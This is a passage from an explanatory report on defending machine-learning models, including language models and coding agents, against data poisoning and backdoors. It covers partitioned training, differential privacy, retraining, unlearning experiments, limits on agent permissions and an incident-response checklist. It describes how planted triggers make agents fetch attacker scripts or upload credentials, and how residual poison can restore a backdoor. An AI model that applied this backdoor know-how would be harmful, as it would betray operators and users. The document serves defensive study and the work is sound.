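The guarantee depends on how the operator assigns examples to parts. The operator has to base each assignment on the example alone, for instance on its hash, because otherwise one extra example could move all the others to different parts. An attacker who alters an existing example can affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so the guarantee covers only 34 altered examples. The operator can instead assign examples by contributor. The classifiers then tolerate 69 malicious contributors, however many examples each one adds, as long as one person can't open hundreds of accounts.

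Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each classifier learns from only a five-hundredth of it. For a large language model, the loss would be too great. By the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is enough to train one model with 500 billion parameters, while a five-hundredth of that corpus is enough for a model with only 1 billion. To get 500 models as good as the single large one, the developer would need 500 separate corpora of 10 trillion tokens and 500 full training runs.

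Even a unanimous vote of 500 models guarantees safety against only 249 poisoned documents, one fewer than Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor. In practice the models would probably tolerate far more, because the guarantee is based on the worst case, in which a single poisoned document is enough to corrupt a model. Even 100 documents were too few to plant that backdoor.

An option that takes less computation is to divide only the data used after pretraining. This doesn't protect against poison from pretraining, but it makes later repairs easier. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes SISA, a 2021 method that splits the data so that deleting an example means retraining only the part that contained it. If 10 of 500 equal parts contain poison, the repair takes about 2% of the original work. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods mainly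 target the training that follows pretraining, and that they give a verifiable guarantee of removal because the retrained model is never trained on the deleted data. The developer has to divide the data before this training begins.

Differential privacy, which Meng and colleagues list as a way to hide individual records, also limits each example's influence. During training, the program caps the size of every example's gradient and adds random noise. In the strictest form, with a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, adding $k$ examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, three poisoned examples could raise the probability of a particular error from 1% to at most about 20%. With five, the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a useful limit against more poisoned examples but requires more noise,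 which lowers accuracy.

### Retraining

Deleting the poisoned data and retraining from scratch removes its effects completely if the operator has found all of it, but any that remains can bring the problem back. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data. Removing 80% of the manipulated examples before retraining was not enough to remove the harm.

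Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why some corrupted examples do more harm than others if a cleanup misses them. A photograph with a random wrong label affects little beyond the model's answer for that photograph, but one with a trigger teaches the same rule as all the deleted ones, so a few can be enough to restore the backdoor. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the operator found 80% of them. The remaining 200 might be enough for the attack to work, since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

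Restoring a snapshot from before the attacker's earliest contribution can be safer than deleting suspicious items from the current data, because the operator needs to know only when the attack began. The model loses everything honest people have added since the snapshot, and the method fails if an earlier malicious contribution went unnoticed.

Restarting from a saved checkpoint saves compute if the model had not been trained on any poison before the checkpoint. This rarely helps in pretraining, because developers usually shuffle the data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first one appears, on average, 1/251 (0.4%) of the way through training. A developer could leave less trusted sources until the end, so that a clean checkpoint covers most of the run. But a backdoor planted late has less time to fade, so the developer would have to test the finished model more carefully.

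### Unlearning

Retraining a large model is so expensive that researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished one. This is called machine unlearning. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step for the poisoned examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla \ell_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

Each step makes the model worse at predicting the poison. The formula has no term for preserving the rest of what the model has learned, and the loss has no upper limit, so too many steps can ruin the model.

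Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive.

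The table shows how well some of the methods restored the image classifier after an attack meant to lower its general accuracy. A classifier trained without the poison reached 89.24% accuracy.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from its old answers on the poison and keep them elsewhere | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
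| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Plain further training on clean data worked best, recovering 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier to random guessing. The paper's text describes SCRUB as failing completely against this kind of attack, but by these figures it recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy in the worst case.

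No method removed every kind of poison, and the methods ranked differently when the poison targeted particular inputs. Further training on clean data kept accuracy high but usually left targeted errors in place. Gradient ascent, which was useless against general damage, reduced targeted errors in the image classifier but was not similarly successful with GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test that operators could reuse. They added faint random noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ per pixel, to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed for each image

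$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the slope of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, these values average zero. None of the methods removed the trace completely, although most had done well on a standard check, which looks for unusually low loss on the deleted examples. An operator who relies on the standard check may wrongly conclude that the poison is gone.

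They tested two explanations on simple linear models. Removing poison requires a larger change to the parameters than removing the same number of clean examples, so a limited budget may run out before the poison is gone. The required change is also almost perpendicular to the direction in which clean data pushes the model. The sticker's weight $v$ in the toy sign classifier is an example, because ordinary clean photographs never change it.

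### What later work changes

Later studies have found methods that work in narrower settings. In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data that was about 10% poisoned. A trigger phrase made the models answer with unrelated science fiction. To remove the backdoor, the researchers used a small sample of the poison and about three times as much clean data. They estimated how strongly each example affected the others, and used those estimates to weight each one during the repair. The trigger then worked less often than it did after repair with three earlier methods, and in one setting the repair was 77 times as fast as retraining.

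This doesn't refute the earlier result. The poison was in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can retrain with fairly little compute anyway, and its effects were easy to notice. Removing a rule that a model learned in pretraining could be much harder.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to a model that summarises text, with a safeguard that other operators could copy. Every ten steps, the program tests the model on 500 clean examples and restores the previous checkpoint if quality falls below 95% of the original score. Removing about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely affected the summaries. The safeguard measures only damage to normal performance, so the operator has to test separately whether the poison is gone.

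Operators rarely have the complete list of poisoned examples that Pawelczyk and colleagues supplied. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse quickly when less than 80% of the bad data is known. Backdoors with simple triggers can sometimes be removed with less. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, weakening the parameters most important to the poison removed a BadNets backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated images were known. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined that method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

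But a method that finds a few parameters responsible for a trigger does badly on scattered wrong labels, whose effects have no common location in the network. REM is designed to handle both kinds of poison. It adds new neurons to the classifier, steers the influence of any undiscovered poison into them while training on the remaining data, and then removes them. In Schoepf and colleagues' tests, it was the only method that did well on random wrong labels, swapped classes and triggers alike, with 10% to 100% of the bad data known. The tests covered only small images, and nobody has shown that the approach works on large language models.

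Two other papers support the original warning. *MUBox* (2025) reports that results on CIFAR-10 varied greatly with the type of attack and the amount of poison. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", treats the findings of Pawelczyk and colleagues as still valid. It argues that poison is an especially good test because it shows whether a model's behaviour has changed, whereas many other tests show only that the model no longer repeats certain text.

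A repair that appears to work may also be temporary. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model answered none of the test questions correctly after unlearning the relevant facts. After further training on 1,000 unrelated, harmless examples, most of the unlearned models recovered some of this knowledge. The experiment used ordinary facts, but planted ones could return the same way. An operator can check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on harmless data and testing it again.

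Attackers can also anticipate the repair: *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that makes certain unlearning methods take more computation for each deletion request. For now, unlearning is best used as a stopgap while a clean model is in training, or as a repair for fine-tuned models whose poison the operator knows well.

### Limits on what agents can do

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions than to rely on clean data, which can't be guaranteed, or on clean post-training, which left their backdoor in place. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to run a particular command to do harm, and a separate program can block that command without any information about the trigger. This matters most for triggers such as a company's name in a folder path, which nobody can remove from users' requests without making the agent useless.

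Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The agent in *SilentCall* could not have uploaded credentials if it had lacked permission to read them. An agent that analyses drug data probably doesn't need an email tool. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer, limits the damage further. If the sandbox has no internet connection, the agent can't fetch an attacker's script, but it also can't install the software that many tasks need.

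A list of approved commands allows some of those tasks. The list should describe whole actions, such as installing a named package from a named server, because approving a general download tool also approves downloads from an attacker. Approving a script after reading it once isn't enough either, because in the attack Hu and colleagues studied, the attacker could change the script on the server at any time. The operator should store the reviewed copy and check its hash before each run.

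Human confirmation suits rare, serious actions, such as deleting a database or sending files outside the company. A person who has to approve hundreds of routine commands a day will probably stop reading them. Confirmation is also least effective in set-up tasks, where Hu and colleagues' backdoor was strongest, because a tired reviewer would expect a download there.

None of these limits stops an agent from doing harm through actions it is allowed to take. A coding agent must be able to write code, so it can write insecure code without breaking any rule. An operator needs a security scanner and a careful reviewer to catch that code.

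### Whether public bases should stay open

The strongest argument for restricting who can contribute is that poisoning a model takes far fewer resources than repairing it. A filter also has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally. Requiring accounts, limiting new contributors and checking identities would make it harder to post thousands of comments or register thousands of fake participants.

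Open editing also lets people repair a shared base. Most vandalism on Wikipedia disappears quickly because anyone who notices it can undo it. If editing required approval, corrections would wait in the same queue as attacks, and editions in languages with few editors would probably suffer most. Some people, such as those who write about their own government, can contribute safely only if they are anonymous. Carlini and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that careless filtering tends to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

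Openness also helps auditors, as it did with the crawler trap's page in FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of semantic communication that restricting access to a knowledge base can make it harder to verify and audit.

Restrictions would also stop fewer attacks than they might seem to. A patient attacker can build up a respectable account, and a dishonest supplier or hospital already has permission to contribute.

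Much of the conflict goes away if people can edit the shared base without immediately influencing a model. Wikipedia can let anyone edit a page at once, while a developer trains only on text that has survived for a week or more. A developer who trains a new model every few months loses very little by waiting. Anonymous contributions can stay in the training set with a lower weight, or enter after a stricter check. This compromise works less well for semantic communication, where devices may need updates quickly, and it doesn't protect chatbots that search the live web. In those systems, the operator has to choose between fresh information and time to check it.

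### What to do when poisoning is suspected

The order of the steps matters because a hasty repair can destroy evidence, and retraining before the attacker's route is closed can let the attacker poison the system again.

1. Save the model, the training data, the logs and the outputs that raised suspicion. Record their hashes, so that investigators can later prove that nobody has changed them.
2. Limit the harm. Take away an agent's network access and credentials, or switch to an older model that doesn't show the problem. Stop importing updates from the suspect base. In semantic communication, return the sender and the receiver to the same earlier version.
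3. Find out whether the model is poisoned at all. Turn off search, try the same input on a model that never trained on the suspect material, and test whether the behaviour depends on a trigger.
4. Trace the source. Compare a downloaded model with the publisher's original file. For data, use the records of origin to find the earliest suspicious contribution and everything else from the same contributors.
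5. Close the route before repairing anything. Block the accounts, enforce the hashes, or remove the source from the next download.
6. Choose a repair that fits the damage. Replace an altered model file with a trusted copy. Delete a false passage from a search collection and rebuild anything derived from it. For a general loss of accuracy, try further training on clean data first. For a backdoor or a dangerous false belief, retrain from a snapshot that predates the attack, and use unlearning only to reduce the harm in the meantime.
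7. Test the repaired model on the original problem, on variations of it and on ordinary tasks. Fine-tune a copy on harmless data and repeat the tests, in case the behaviour comes back.
8. Tell the people who maintain the base and anyone who has built on the poisoned model. Other systems may have trained on the same material, and their operators can't look for a problem they haven't heard of.
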